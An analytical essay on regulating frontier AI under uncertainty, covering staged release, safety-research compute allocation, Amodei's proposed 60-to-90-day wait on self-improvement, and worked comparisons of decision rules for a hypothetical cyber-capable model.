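A government or developer can take a middle course between a full release and a ban by giving a limited group access and watching what happens. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) presents a model in which uncertainty alone leads to this kind of beta testing. If the expected harm from full release is small, the developer releases to everyone at once. If that harm is large, each early user adds an expected loss, but a small group may still produce information worth having before the next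 decision.

Their formula for the size of the group depends on Λ, the ratio of the expected gain from better decisions later to the expected cost of each early user. Let N be the population, κ the number of users needed to be certain of getting the information, and α a number below 1 that describes how quickly the chance of learning rises with the number of users. The best number of test users, as long as it is below κ, is:

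κ × (αΛN / κ)^(1 / (1 − α))

If α is 0.5, the exponent is 2, so a developer who sees a ratio twice as high as the regulator sees would run a test four times as large. Guerreiro and colleagues expect developers to see a higher ratio, because they bear only part of any harm and tend to be more optimistic about it.

The usual economic remedy is to tax the harm. A tax on actual damage doesn't fully work in this model because an optimistic developer expects to pay little. A tax on expected damage would have to be adjusted for the developer's beliefs, and developers could claim to be more pessimistic than they are in order to pay less. In the paper's two-stage solution, the regulator first either allows immediate release or requires a test on a limited group. If it requires a test, it uses the results to decide whether the product may be released more widely. The regulator doesn't need to know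 what the developer believes for this solution to work.

In separate work on the direction of innovation, Gans finds that liability after the fact often works better than restrictions in advance. That seems right when the harm is modest and a company can pay for it. It is much less convincing for catastrophes, since no developer could pay for an epidemic that killed a million people.

A regulator may not know how quickly a developer learns from a test, or whether it will honestly report what it learns. Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) finds that the policy that does best in the worst case is a fixed tax on risky research combined with a hard limit on experimentation. Regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test a product on a limited number of users under supervision, are similar. More than 50 financial regulators have adopted them since Britain's did in 2015, according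 to Guerreiro and colleagues. Acemoglu and Lensman propose a sandbox for whole sectors, in which sectors with little potential for damage may adopt a technology freely and the others must wait until a set date.

Staged release can make a weak test worth waiting for. In the two-period example, suppose that vetted users account for half of the first period's benefit and that giving them access creates no danger. The value of waiting for the test that catches half of dangerous cases then rises from 1.75 to 6.75, which is higher than the value of immediate release. The test now has to catch only 37 percent of dangerous cases for waiting to be worthwhile. The assumption that vetted access is safe deserves checking, because a vetted user may misuse the model or someone may steal it from them.

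### What the Mythos release revealed

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave a limited group of organizations access to its Claude Mythos model. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the company had declined to release the model publicly because it was too good at finding software flaws. Guerreiro and colleagues say that when they first presented their paper, people often thought it implausible that a company would restrict its own product to learn about risks. They cite Glasswing as a real case.

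The project partly resembles a beta test in the economists' model, which gives a product to ordinary members of the public to find out what would happen if everyone had it. But Anthropic chose organizations that could use the model to repair software, so the project was also meant to give defenders a head start.

The restricted release produced evidence that a laboratory could not have produced. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that by November, VulnCheck had counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more that the company had reported to the software's maintainers. About 4 percent of the total had a recorded fix. The ledger may lag behind the repairs, but the figures suggest that maintainers' time was scarcer than the ability to find flaws. An analyst who had assumed before April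 that each discovered flaw would soon be repaired would have overestimated the benefit of the head start. Given these figures, whether a longer restriction looks more useful or pointless depends on whether repairs would continue during it.

Glasswing could reveal much less about misuse, because vetted defenders had little reason to attack anyone or to break the model's safeguards. To learn about misuse from a restricted release, the developer would have to include people whose job is to attack the safeguards, and give them enough time and the same tools criminals have.

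Some skeptics also doubt companies' motives for warning about their own AI. Scientific American notes that Anthropic's June warnings about AI improving itself came days after the company filed confidentially to go public, and that critics saw the warnings as a business strategy. A company that calls its product too dangerous to release is also advertising how capable the product is. A regulator could reduce this doubt by having an independent body examine the evidence behind a decision to withhold a product.

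### Paying for evidence instead of waiting for it

Society may also learn about safety because someone does the research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its computing power between serving customers, making AI more capable and making it safer. The modeled period starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human experts in every field. The period lasts 18 months if the developer devotes half of its computing power to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and the rest to serving customers.

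Slowing capability research has opposing effects on risk in this model. Part of the risk accumulates each month that a powerful AI system is in use, so a slower pace adds to it. Another part comes from each gain in capability and doesn't depend on the pace. But a slower pace also gives safety research more time before each new level of capability, and the resulting knowledge reduces both parts of the risk.

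In a hypothetical example, 12 months of development carry a cumulative risk (the sum of the monthly risks) of 0.12 from use and 0.12 from gains in capability. The total of 0.24 corresponds to a 21 percent chance of catastrophe. Spreading the same development over 18 months raises the risk from use to 0.18 and the total to 0.30. The delay therefore reduces the danger only if the extra safety knowledge cuts that total by more than a fifth, to below 0.24.

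*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a companion paper, points out that data centers keep growing during a full pause, so the developer reaches later levels of capability with more computing power. In Gan's main scenario, computing power doubles every six months and research speed rises with its square root. A developer that paused for six months would therefore resume research at about 1.4 times its earlier speed and recover part of the delay.

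Gan finds that most of the available gain doesn't require delay. The regulator moves computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, and leaves the timetable for capability unchanged. Customers lose about two months' worth of services. An initial 75 percent chance of catastrophe falls to 51 percent, and an initial 25 percent chance falls to 14 percent. The best of the tested rules that also slowed capability research did less than one percentage point better.

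Computing power for additional safety work can come from customers or from capability research. The better source depends on what happens to the computing power that capability research no longer needs at the end of the period. If it can serve customers at once, they lose a lot from delay, so taking computing power from them early does less harm than slowing capability research. If customers would receive less than about 64 percent of the total afterwards, slowing capability research does less harm.

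These percentages come from judgments about risk and about how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. They are more useful for comparing policies than for deciding whether any policy is safe enough, since few governments would accept a 14 percent chance of catastrophe. Still, the model includes a cost that is easy to overlook in an option-value calculation. An analyst who counts better evidence as a benefit of delay should say who will produce that evidence and with what resources.

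### The proposal for a 60 to 90 day wait

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers should slow down so that work on preventing risks can keep up. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined legislation with five elements, including compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. The speed limit, which Lifland (2026) quotes in full in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, would make developers wait an initial 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models. An agency could extend this period substantially.

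The wait applies to research use and wouldn't by itself keep the model from customers, so it would do little direct harm to today's users. It would mostly hurt future users, because subsequent models would reach them later. If the model is released during the wait, the developer could learn from public use, but the law would need to stop rivals from using the model for the research that its developer had to postpone.

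Anthropic promised to try a 14-day version voluntarily. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei had also disclosed a training delay, which Lifland puts at six weeks.

The resulting delay is different from the length of the wait, because developers keep working with the previous model and because each new model has its own wait. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, and Lifland both used the AI Futures Project's model of AI development to estimate it:

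| Restriction | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 60 to 90 day wait | Full automation of AI research | 2 months |
| 60 to 90 day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
| Six-week delay to one training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |

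The estimates share a model, so their agreement adds little confidence, and Lifland warns that the uncertainty is wide. They still show why the details of a restriction matter. A six-week delay to one training run has a much smaller effect than a 14-day wait, because research on everything else continues.

Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The proposal would provide 126 days, about a third of a year. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the 14-day promise hopelessly inadequate and compares Amodei to someone driving toward a canyon in thick fog who slows down slightly when he should stop.

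### What 90 days could teach

The two-period example can show how much a short wait has to reveal. Treat each period as a year, and suppose that the government delays the whole release by a fraction w of a year. Waiting is then worthwhile if:

q > bw / (p(L − b(2 − w)))

A shorter wait gives up less benefit, so it can be worthwhile even with a less informative test. How many problems the test catches depends on how long they take to appear. If a problem has a constant chance of appearing each day and takes m days to appear on average, d days of testing will reveal it with probability 1 − e^(−d/m).

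| Length of wait | Share of dangerous cases the test must catch | Share it catches if problems take 30 days on average | Share it catches if problems take a year on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 3% | 37% | 4% |
| 60 days | 13% | 86% | 15% |
| 90 days | 20% | 95% | 22% |
| 1 year | 74% | Nearly 100% | 63% |

For problems that appear within weeks, waiting 60 to 90 days is a good choice because it catches most of them at a quarter or less of the cost of waiting a year. For problems that take a year to appear, the benefits of a short wait barely exceed its costs, and waiting a full year is worse than releasing immediately. These figures apply to a delay in public release. The cost of Amodei's wait is different and harder to estimate, but the same limit on what testers can find applies.

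Problems that take a long time to appear may be the more important ones. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, expects more capable models to have faults that short tests are unlikely to expose, such as those in long projects, in memory or in large groups of agents working together. The essay suggests a minimum wait of 10 days at first, possibly rising to 90. The wait would begin when the developer sent an auditor a digital fingerprint of the exact model, and until it ended the developer could use that version only for safety testing. In an emergency, the auditor could let the developer use a particular version early, for instance to counter another model that was already doing damage.

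A fixed period is easy to enforce, but developers could let it pass without learning much. Amodei's other proposals, for compulsory testing and outside evaluators, would help prevent that. A rule could also make the end of the wait depend on the test results, but then someone would again have to judge when a model is safe enough.

### Competition during the wait

A developer that waits alone may fall behind those that don't. A law would remove most of this problem among American companies, since they would all have to wait, but it wouldn't bind developers abroad. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic's view that a meaningful slowdown would need several well-funded laboratories in several countries to agree.

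The best Chinese open-weight model was 93 days behind in December 2026, so a delay of 3.5 to 5 months could use up the measured lead, but it might not, because developers that learn from American models would slow down too. In the two-period example, if there is an even chance that a foreign rival supplies the capability to everyone at once, the gain and the cost of waiting both halve, and the test still has to catch 74 percent of dangerous cases to justify waiting. If the rival's version would reach criminals but no lawful users, waiting for even a perfect test would avoid an expected loss of only 6, at a cost of 10.

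Amodei and Lifland draw opposite conclusions from international competition. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland wants research to pause while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China, and thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead. Their disagreement is partly about how quickly safety research can produce answers. If that research needs five more years, a 126-day delay provides about 7 percent of the time.

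David Sacks called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning that established companies would use the rules to protect themselves (AIAIAI.FYI, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits*, 2026). The charge is weaker against the proposed wait than against general compliance duties, because the wait would fall hardest on companies whose new models are ahead of everyone else's. A smaller developer catching up to an existing model might not have to wait, depending on how the law defined "significantly greater capabilities".

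The timing of a delay also affects what anyone learns from it. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that a pause that comes too early stops researchers from discovering when the most dangerous period will be, and takes place when safety work is less productive. It recommends brakes that officials can tighten or loosen, such as a limit that rises at an adjustable rate or a variable tax. Gan attributes to Koh and Sanguanmoo a model with an adjustable speed limit, in which the developer learns both by doing and by waiting. Amodei's wait could also be adjustable, because the agency could lengthen it as evidence accumulated. But such a brake is worth having only if the agency can also shorten the wait when the evidence is reassuring, and Amodei's text mentions only increases.

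## Choosing a decision rule, with a worked appraisal

The two-period example assumed a 15 percent chance that a capability is dangerous. For a real capability, analysts usually have either no such figure or several that differ by a factor of ten. The choice of decision rule can then affect the answer as much as the data do. The main options are expected value, break-even analysis, robust decision-making, worst-case or precautionary rules, and multi-criteria scoring. They are easiest to compare when applied to the same case.

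### An illustrative case

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that is much better than its rivals at finding and exploiting software flaws. The government could do nothing, hold the model back for 90 days, let only security firms and software maintainers use it for the first 90 days (staged access), or ban it indefinitely. All the figures are invented except how far rival models lag behind.

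The model would add $20 billion of value a year beyond what substitutes provide, based on the surplus formula with $20 billion of revenue and an elasticity of 0.5, so a 90-day hold costs $4.9 billion. Immediate release might lead to a cyberattack that causes $500 billion of damage. The hold removes 30 percent of that risk by giving the developer time to strengthen safeguards and report flaws.

Staged access preserves 40 percent of the value during the wait, so it costs $3.0 billion. It prevents 25 percent of the expected loss. Vetted users would repair more software than the developer could alone, but one of them might misuse or leak the model.

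The indefinite ban costs $10.8 billion and prevents 40 percent of the expected loss if an equally good open-weight model becomes available to everyone after six and a half months, the midpoint of Epoch AI's six-to-seven-month range for cybersecurity. Compliance costs and discounting are small enough to ignore here.

### Expected value

The expected value of each option is:

Net benefit = s × p × L − C

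Here p is the chance that immediate release leads to the attack, over and above the risk from existing tools. L is the loss, s is the share the option prevents, and C is the forgone value. If p is 3 percent, staged access comes out slightly ahead:

| Option | Cost | Share prevented | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | $0 | 0% | $0 |
| Staged access | $3.0bn | 25% | $0.8bn |
| 90-day hold | $4.9bn | 30% | −$0.4bn |
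| Indefinite ban | $10.8bn | 40% | −$4.8bn |

The rule requires a list of outcomes and a probability for each. Carpenter and colleagues point out that an analyst of frontier AI may have neither. The economist Frank Knight described uncertainty in which people can list the possible events but can't assign probabilities to them. John Kay and Mervyn King use the term "radical uncertainty" for situations in which people can't even imagine all the relevant events.

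In their April 2026 review, Ziosi and colleagues call cost-benefit analysis "poorly suited" to safety-critical decisions under high uncertainty. They say it deals poorly with effects on public goods and with harms that nobody can quantify. They take this criticism from a 2019 international standard on risk assessment, which predates today's frontier models, and don't test it on an actual AI decision. They also find that robust decision-making and multi-criteria scoring are largely untested for frontier AI. The review therefore gives good reason to distrust a single net figure, though only weak support for choosing another method.

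US agencies' methods have the same gap. Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) notes that official techniques work when analysts can quantify probabilities with reasonable confidence, but that decision science has no consensus method for uncertain catastrophes.

### When extreme losses dominate

Expected value can also fail even when analysts have probabilities. In a 2009 paper on climate change, the economist Martin Weitzman argued that extreme losses can dominate the calculation, a result he called the dismal theorem.

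Weitzman's argument starts with an analyst who doesn't know how much outcomes can vary. With few observations, the analyst has to allow for much more variation than has been seen, so the probability of a disaster falls only slowly as its size grows. Statisticians call this a fat tail. Weitzman combined it with a standard assumption about welfare, that each further loss of consumption hurts more as people get poorer, without any limit as consumption approaches zero. The harm from the worst outcomes then grows faster than their probability falls, and the expected loss is infinite. Taken literally, this result implies that society should give up almost everything it has to reduce the risk.

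In a simpler example, a loss ten times as large is always one tenth as likely. Losses between $1 billion and $10 billion then add as much to the expected loss as losses between $10 billion and $100 billion, and each larger tenfold range adds the same amount again. The total therefore grows without limit as the analyst includes larger losses, and any finite figure depends on where the analyst stops.

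William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions, including the assumption that near-zero consumption is infinitely bad. The same assumption would justify unlimited spending to prevent an asteroid strike, a conclusion no society accepts. Robert Pindyck showed that if there is a limit to how bad a loss can be, a fat tail doesn't necessarily justify more spending than a thin one. In later work with Ian Martin, he added that a society facing several possible catastrophes can't assess each one separately, because paying to avert one leaves less to spend on the others.

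These replies remove the infinity, which Weitzman himself didn't take literally. In practice, though, the answer may still depend on the size and probability of an extreme loss that nobody can estimate. If the illustrative case also includes a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $100 trillion loss, roughly a year of world output, and each option prevents the same share of it as before, staged access still ranks first. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the ban ranks first, with a net benefit of about $35 billion, and nobody could distinguish between those two probabilities by testing the model.

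Broughel, of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, tells AI regulators in *Rules for Robots* to avoid "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment in which someone extracts money by threatening an enormous harm that is almost certainly imaginary. The advice is fair when the only argument for a risk is its size. It has less force when experts can describe how the harm would happen, as they can for a large cyberattack. Restrictions can also have extreme outcomes. A ban that kept defenders from finding a flaw that a hostile state already knew about could make the worst attack more likely. An analyst who includes the extreme outcomes of one option should look for them in the others.

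### Break-even analysis

The probability at which a restriction breaks even is:

p* = C / (s × L)

For the 90-day hold, that is $4.9 billion divided by 30 percent of $500 billion, or 3.3 percent. The government then only has to judge whether the chance of the attack is above or below 3.3 percent.

The result depends on what share of the loss the hold would prevent, and rivals can reduce it. If a rival's model reaches criminals halfway through the hold while lawful users keep waiting, that share might fall from 30 percent to 15 percent.

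| Value of the model per year | Break-even if the hold prevents 30% | 15% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5bn | 0.8% | 1.6% | 4.9% |
| $20bn | 3.3% | 6.6% | 20% |
| $50bn | 8.2% | 16% | 49% |

If the rival's model also serves lawful users, the cost and benefit of the hold both halve, so the break-even probability stays at 3.3 percent.

The Regulatory Review's *Managing Uncertainty in Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026) recommends this method over putting a dollar figure on some effects and merely describing others. Its example is a 2015 food-safety rule from the Food and Drug Administration. Outbreaks and deliberate contamination are too sporadic to forecast, so the agency calculated how much illness the rule would have to prevent to justify its costs. Gibson and Tang's Harvard Kennedy School working paper, *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), lists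 the method as one option for AI rules that standard cost-benefit analysis can't easily handle.

Food safety regulators can compare the break-even figure with past illness because outbreaks happen every year. Without such a record, people can disagree about whether the 3.3 percent is high.

Testing each restriction only against doing nothing can also lead to the wrong choice. If experts put the chance of attack at 5 percent, the hold passes easily, with a net benefit of $2.6 billion. Staged access is worth $3.3 billion. The analyst should therefore calculate the break-even probability between each pair of options, which gives these ranges:

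| Chance of the attack | Best option |
|---|---|
| Below 2.4% | No action |
| 2.4% to 7.9% | Staged access |
| 7.9% to 11.8% | 90-day hold |
| Above 11.8% | Indefinite ban |

Even if each appraisal in a series is correct, the total risk can grow too large. Ziosi and colleagues warn of a "boiling frog" effect when developers measure each model's risk against the previous one. If ten releases in a row each add half a percentage point to the chance of a large attack, none reaches the 2.4 percent at which the government should act, but together they add 5 percentage points.

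### Testing options across many futures

Robust decision-making, a method developed by researchers at RAND, is used to find an option that does tolerably well in many different futures. The analyst tests every option in each future, finds the conditions in which the favored one does badly, and redesigns it to do better in them. Planners use the method widely for climate and disaster risks. It requires a model that can calculate results for each future, but the analyst doesn't have to estimate how likely each future is.

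A small version for this case has nine futures, each pairing a chance of attack (0.5, 3 or 10 percent) with a value for the model ($5 billion, $20 billion or $50 billion a year). An option's regret in a given future is the net benefit of the best option in that future minus its own.

| Option | Futures in which it is best | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 4 | $17.3bn |
| Staged access | 2 | $6.8bn |
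| 90-day hold | 1 | $11.6bn |
| Indefinite ban | 2 | $26.1bn |

Staged access is the best choice in only two futures, but its regret never exceeds $6.8 billion. Its regret is highest when the model is very valuable and the danger is small. The agency could reduce that regret by ending the wait early if vetted users find little danger.

The result depends on which futures the analyst includes. If the analyst drops the three in which the model is worth $50 billion a year, the hold has the smallest maximum regret, at $4.2 billion against $5.5 billion for staged access. A developer could weaken the case for a hold by insisting that the analyst include a future based on a very optimistic sales forecast. The analyst can guard against this by having opponents and supporters agree on the futures before anyone sees the results.

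Writers who favor different policies also recommend keeping options open. Gibson and Tang treat regulation as an investment that a government can later delay, expand, revise or abandon. *Radical Optionality* advises governments to avoid overregulating in the short term while they build the ability to regulate well later. AEI's *The Value of Waiting* uses the same financial theory to argue for holding AI rules in reserve. AEI's conclusion holds only if regulators can still act usefully after release, which they can't do with an open-weight model.

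### Worst-case and precautionary rules

A worst-case rule, or maximin, chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and it needs no probabilities. Here it favors no action, although people often expect it to favor restriction. A hold or a ban makes the $500 billion attack less likely but doesn't rule it out, so the worst outcome of either is the attack plus the cost of the restriction. Maximin favors a restriction only if the restriction rules out the disaster or reduces the damage.

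The philosopher Stephen Gardiner has argued that maximin is reasonable when decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and face unacceptable outcomes under the alternatives. A capability that could cause extinction and has only slight benefits might meet these conditions. A model that saves lives or repairs hospital software doesn't meet the second condition, because decision-makers would care about those gains.

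A strong precautionary principle forbids an activity until someone proves it safe. Cass Sunstein objects that this gives no guidance when restricting the activity is also risky, since the principle then forbids both choices. A weak version only rules out using scientific uncertainty as an excuse for not taking cost-effective precautions. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) finds that weak forms of these two principles are compatible guides for AI. That is convincing, but supporters and opponents of a hold can both accept such weak principles, so they won't settle whether to impose one.

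Gibson and Tang think policymakers should err on the side of caution because AI could do near-existential harm. They also want governments to monitor what happens and reopen their decisions, so they don't treat caution as a substitute for evidence. One way to apply their advice is to act at a probability somewhat below break-even and publish the margin. A government that held back the illustrative model at a probability of 2.5 percent would accept an expected net cost of about $1.2 billion for the sake of caution.

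Other industries express precaution as numerical limits. Ziosi and colleagues cite the US aviation standard, under which failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators call a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year unacceptable and one below 1 in a million broadly acceptable. Between those limits, operators must reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable.

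Such limits prevent an agency from accepting a high risk of death because the profit is large enough. But they require a way to measure the risk, which aviation and nuclear engineers have developed from decades of failures and component tests. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, and a model's score on a hacking test doesn't measure how likely an attack is or how much damage it would do.

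### Multi-criteria scoring

Multi-criteria scoring gives each option points on several criteria and adds them up using weights. It suits effects that people care about but can't price, such as privacy or discrimination. People must agree on the weights to use it, and the results can change with how the analyst divides the criteria.

Suppose officials score the four options out of 10:

| Option | Security | Benefit to users | Average |
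|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Staged access | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| 90-day hold | 7 | 6 | 6.5 |
| Indefinite ban | 10 | 0 | 5 |

Staged access wins. Now suppose they split the security criterion into three, covering attacks on companies, hospitals and government, keep the same scores, and give all four criteria equal weight. The ban now wins with 7.5, and staged access comes last among the three restrictions with 6.5, although nobody has learned anything new about the model. If a government uses this method, it should fix the criteria and weights before scoring, and it shouldn't count the same harm under two criteria.

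### Which input decides the ranking

Some inputs affect the first choice in the illustrative case more than others. The table shows how far each input can change before staged access loses first place, with the chance of attack at 3 percent and the other inputs unchanged.

| Input | Central value | Staged access ranks first if it is | Who would supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of attack | 3% | 2.4% to 7.9% | Experts, by elicitation |
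| Size of the loss | $500bn | $395bn to $1,315bn | Insurers, from a scenario |
| Value of the model per year | $20bn | $7.6bn to $25bn | The developer's sales forecast |
| Share prevented by staged access | 25% | Above 20% | Security testers |
| Share prevented by the hold | 30% | Below 38% | Security testers |

The probability of the loss, its size and the value of the model affect the ranking only through one ratio, the expected loss divided by the model's value for a year. Staged access ranks first when this ratio is between about 0.6 and 2. At the central values, the ratio is 0.75, close to the lower limit.

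Of those three inputs, the probability matters most because it is the least certain. It varies twentyfold across the nine futures above, while staged access wins only within a range that spans a little over a factor of three. Evidence on whether the probability is 1 percent or 5 percent would help much more than a more precise estimate of the developer's revenue.

Once the government has decided to act, the choice between staged access and a hold depends on how much less of the loss staged access prevents. Staged access costs 60 percent as much as the hold, which prevents 30 percent of the loss, so it has to prevent at least 18 percent. Below that, it isn't the best option at any probability. If vetted users repair enough software for staged access to prevent 30 percent or more, it beats the hold at every probability.

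For a decision like this one, break-even comparisons between every pair of options are probably the best main result, with the regret table as a check, because the comparisons show exactly which judgment officials have to make. Expected value becomes more useful as elicitation and incident data narrow the plausible range for the probability. A fixed limit on risk makes sense for harms so large that no plausible benefit would justify them.

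### Reporting the result

A report on this case should open with the conditions under which staged access is the best option, rather than with its $0.8 billion net benefit, which is a less accurate summary. Staged access is best if the chance of a $500 billion attack is between 2.4 and 7.9 percent. Below that range, releasing the model is better. The opening should also state that the estimate of the model's value comes from its developer. The full range of results, from the nine futures or a larger set, should come next.

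Naming the source of each figure helps readers see which way it may be wrong, since a developer may exaggerate the model's value and a security agency may exaggerate the threat. If both supply inputs, their errors may partly cancel, but the analyst shouldn't rely on that. The analyst can rerun the calculation with each side's figures. If the ranking is the same both times, the dispute over the inputs doesn't affect the decision.

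Unquantified effects need the same prominence as the figures. Agencies quantify costs far more often than benefits. In one study of US education rules cited by The Regulatory Review, 71 percent of the analyses gave a dollar value for costs and only 4 percent did so for benefits. Totals from such analyses can't show whether a rule is worthwhile. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK Artificial Intelligence Regulation Impact Assessment* (2023) gave its preferred option a net present social value of −£351.1 million. A government that prefers an option with a negative total must expect benefits that the total leaves out, and it should say how large they would need to be, which in this case is at least £351.1 million.

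*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more demanding record. It covers the purpose of the decision, whether it is reversible, the consequences of being wrong in each direction, and which evidence would change the recommendation. The decision-maker also records what they don't understand and whether the decision depends on it.

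This list exposed two gaps in a trial where a fictional robotics company had to decide whether to invest in controls for an AI coding agent. The decision depended on a 1 in 10,000 risk figure and on the cost of declining or delaying, but the decision-maker's record didn't show an understanding of how the figure was derived or how large the cost was. The trial illustrates how an official could approve a precise-looking figure without knowing where it came from. Because it was a role-play that tested few of the proposed checks, it doesn't show that the method improves decisions.

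### How reviewers treat uncertain estimates

The White House's *Regulatory Impact Analysis*, a primer for the agencies whose rules OIRA reviews, treats unquantified effects and uncertainty as separate steps in the analysis. Under the 2003 guidelines, OMB expects a formal probability analysis for rules with an economic impact above $1 billion, and it may return a rule whose analysis is inadequate. A 90-day hold costing $4.9 billion would exceed that threshold.

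A formal probability analysis gives each uncertain input a distribution instead of a single value. Suppose the chance of attack lies between 0.5 and 10 percent and the model's value between $5 billion and $50 billion a year, with every doubling inside each range equally likely. Taking no action is the best option 44 percent of the time, staged access 37 percent, the ban 11 percent and the hold 8 percent. But staged access has the highest average net benefit, about $1.1 billion, because it avoids some large losses when the danger is high. An agency that judges options by expected value would therefore be wrong to recommend no action just because it is most often best.

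Since February 2025, OIRA's review has also covered independent agencies (Graham and Noe, 2026, *Durable Changes in White House Regulatory Review*). These include the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), both of which could regulate AI products.

Courts generally ask whether the agency explained itself reasonably, and they don't accept uncertainty as an excuse for leaving costs out. In 2005 the Securities and Exchange Commission told the federal appeals court in Washington that it couldn't reliably predict how mutual funds would comply with a new governance rule. The court said the agency still had to determine the economic effects "as best it can", even if that meant guessing between competing estimates. An honest range with reasons should meet that standard, but a statement that the effects of a new AI capability are unknowable probably wouldn't, at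 least where a statute requires the agency to consider costs.

Judges have also become more willing to weigh costs against benefits. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015) the Supreme Court held that no regulation is "appropriate" if it does significantly more harm than good. In 2023 the Fifth Circuit, which includes Texas, struck down a fishing rule because its small benefits bore no rational relationship to its financial and privacy costs. In 2026 a federal judge in Texas vacated a merger-notification rule that had tripled companies' costs, because the Federal Trade Commission hadn't shown that the benefits bore a reasonable relationship to the costs and hadn't considered less burdensome alternatives. An agency that ordered a 90-day hold without analyzing staged access could lose in court for the same failure to consider alternatives.

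Graham and Noe, who both worked at OIRA under President George W. Bush, go further and argue that *Loper Bright* (2024) makes cost-benefit analysis a necessity. In that case, the Supreme Court stopped deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. The ruling itself was about who interprets the law, and several of the cases they rely on come from the Fifth Circuit and the Texas courts below it, so a court elsewhere might demand less. But opponents of a national rule can often choose where to sue, so an agency would be wise to prepare for the strictest court.

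Security restrictions have fared better in court. In 2021 the Fifth Circuit upheld an FCC rule that barred carriers from spending certain federal subsidies on equipment from companies that threatened national security. Huawei argued that the agency had ignored economic evidence and narrower options, such as testing individual products. According to a case summary, Midpage's *Huawei Tech USA v. FCC*, the court found that the agency had explained why it rejected those options and had reasonably assessed costs and benefits. The agency's reliance on the judgments of expert security bodies also counted in its favor.

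That precedent supports accepting uncertain estimates in a security case, but it offers weaker support for an agency's legal authority to act. The court deferred to the FCC's reading of the phrase "quality services", and *Loper Bright* has since ended that kind of deference. An agency that tried to hold back an AI model under an equally vague phrase would have to persuade a court that its reading was the best one.

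### Planning the evaluation before the hold begins

Following Fraas and colleagues' advice to plan the evaluation when adopting a rule, the agency could collect these data under staged access:

| Question | Data to collect | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Did early access speed up repairs? | Days from each flaw's discovery to its repair | Software projects with early and late access |
| What did the wait cost? | Applications for access, refusals, and the tools applicants used instead | The value forecast before the hold |
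| Did rivals catch up? | Monthly scores of rival models on the same cybersecurity tests | The six-to-seven-month lag |
| Did the safeguards work? | Attempts to break them, and attacks traced to the model | Results of tests before release |

The best comparison group would come from a lottery. If more software projects apply for early access than the developer can support, the agency can choose among the qualified ones at random and give the rest access after 90 days. Suppose 200 projects get early access and 200 wait. If 55 percent of the early group and 40 percent of the waiting group repair their serious flaws within 30 days, the gap of 15 percentage points is about three times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

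The lottery should assign software projects rather than the companies that use them. When one company repairs a shared program, companies in the other group benefit too, so a comparison between companies would understate the effect.

A trial of this size can't measure the catastrophe itself. If 1 percent of projects suffer a serious attack within 90 days, each group would have about two attacked projects, far too few to compare. Officials would still have to estimate how much the chance of a $500 billion loss falls when repairs are faster. But the trial would replace the invented 25 percent with a figure based partly on evidence.

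The agency should set a review date early enough to act on the results, for example day 75 of a 90-day hold, and write down in advance what would lead it to release the model or extend the hold. An extension needs its own appraisal, because the first 90 days may have achieved most of the protection. In the illustrative case, a 3.3 percent chance of attack was enough for the first 90 days to be better than no action, but extending the hold until rivals catch up would be better than ending it only if the chance exceeded 11.8 percent.

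An expiry clause ends the hold automatically unless the agency publishes new findings that justify another period. With an 80 percent chance of renewal every 90 days, however, the hold's expected cost rises from $4.9 billion to about $9.5 billion, even if rivals end the loss after six and a half months. The duty to collect and publish data should continue after the hold expires, because attackers may take months to make use of a newly released model.
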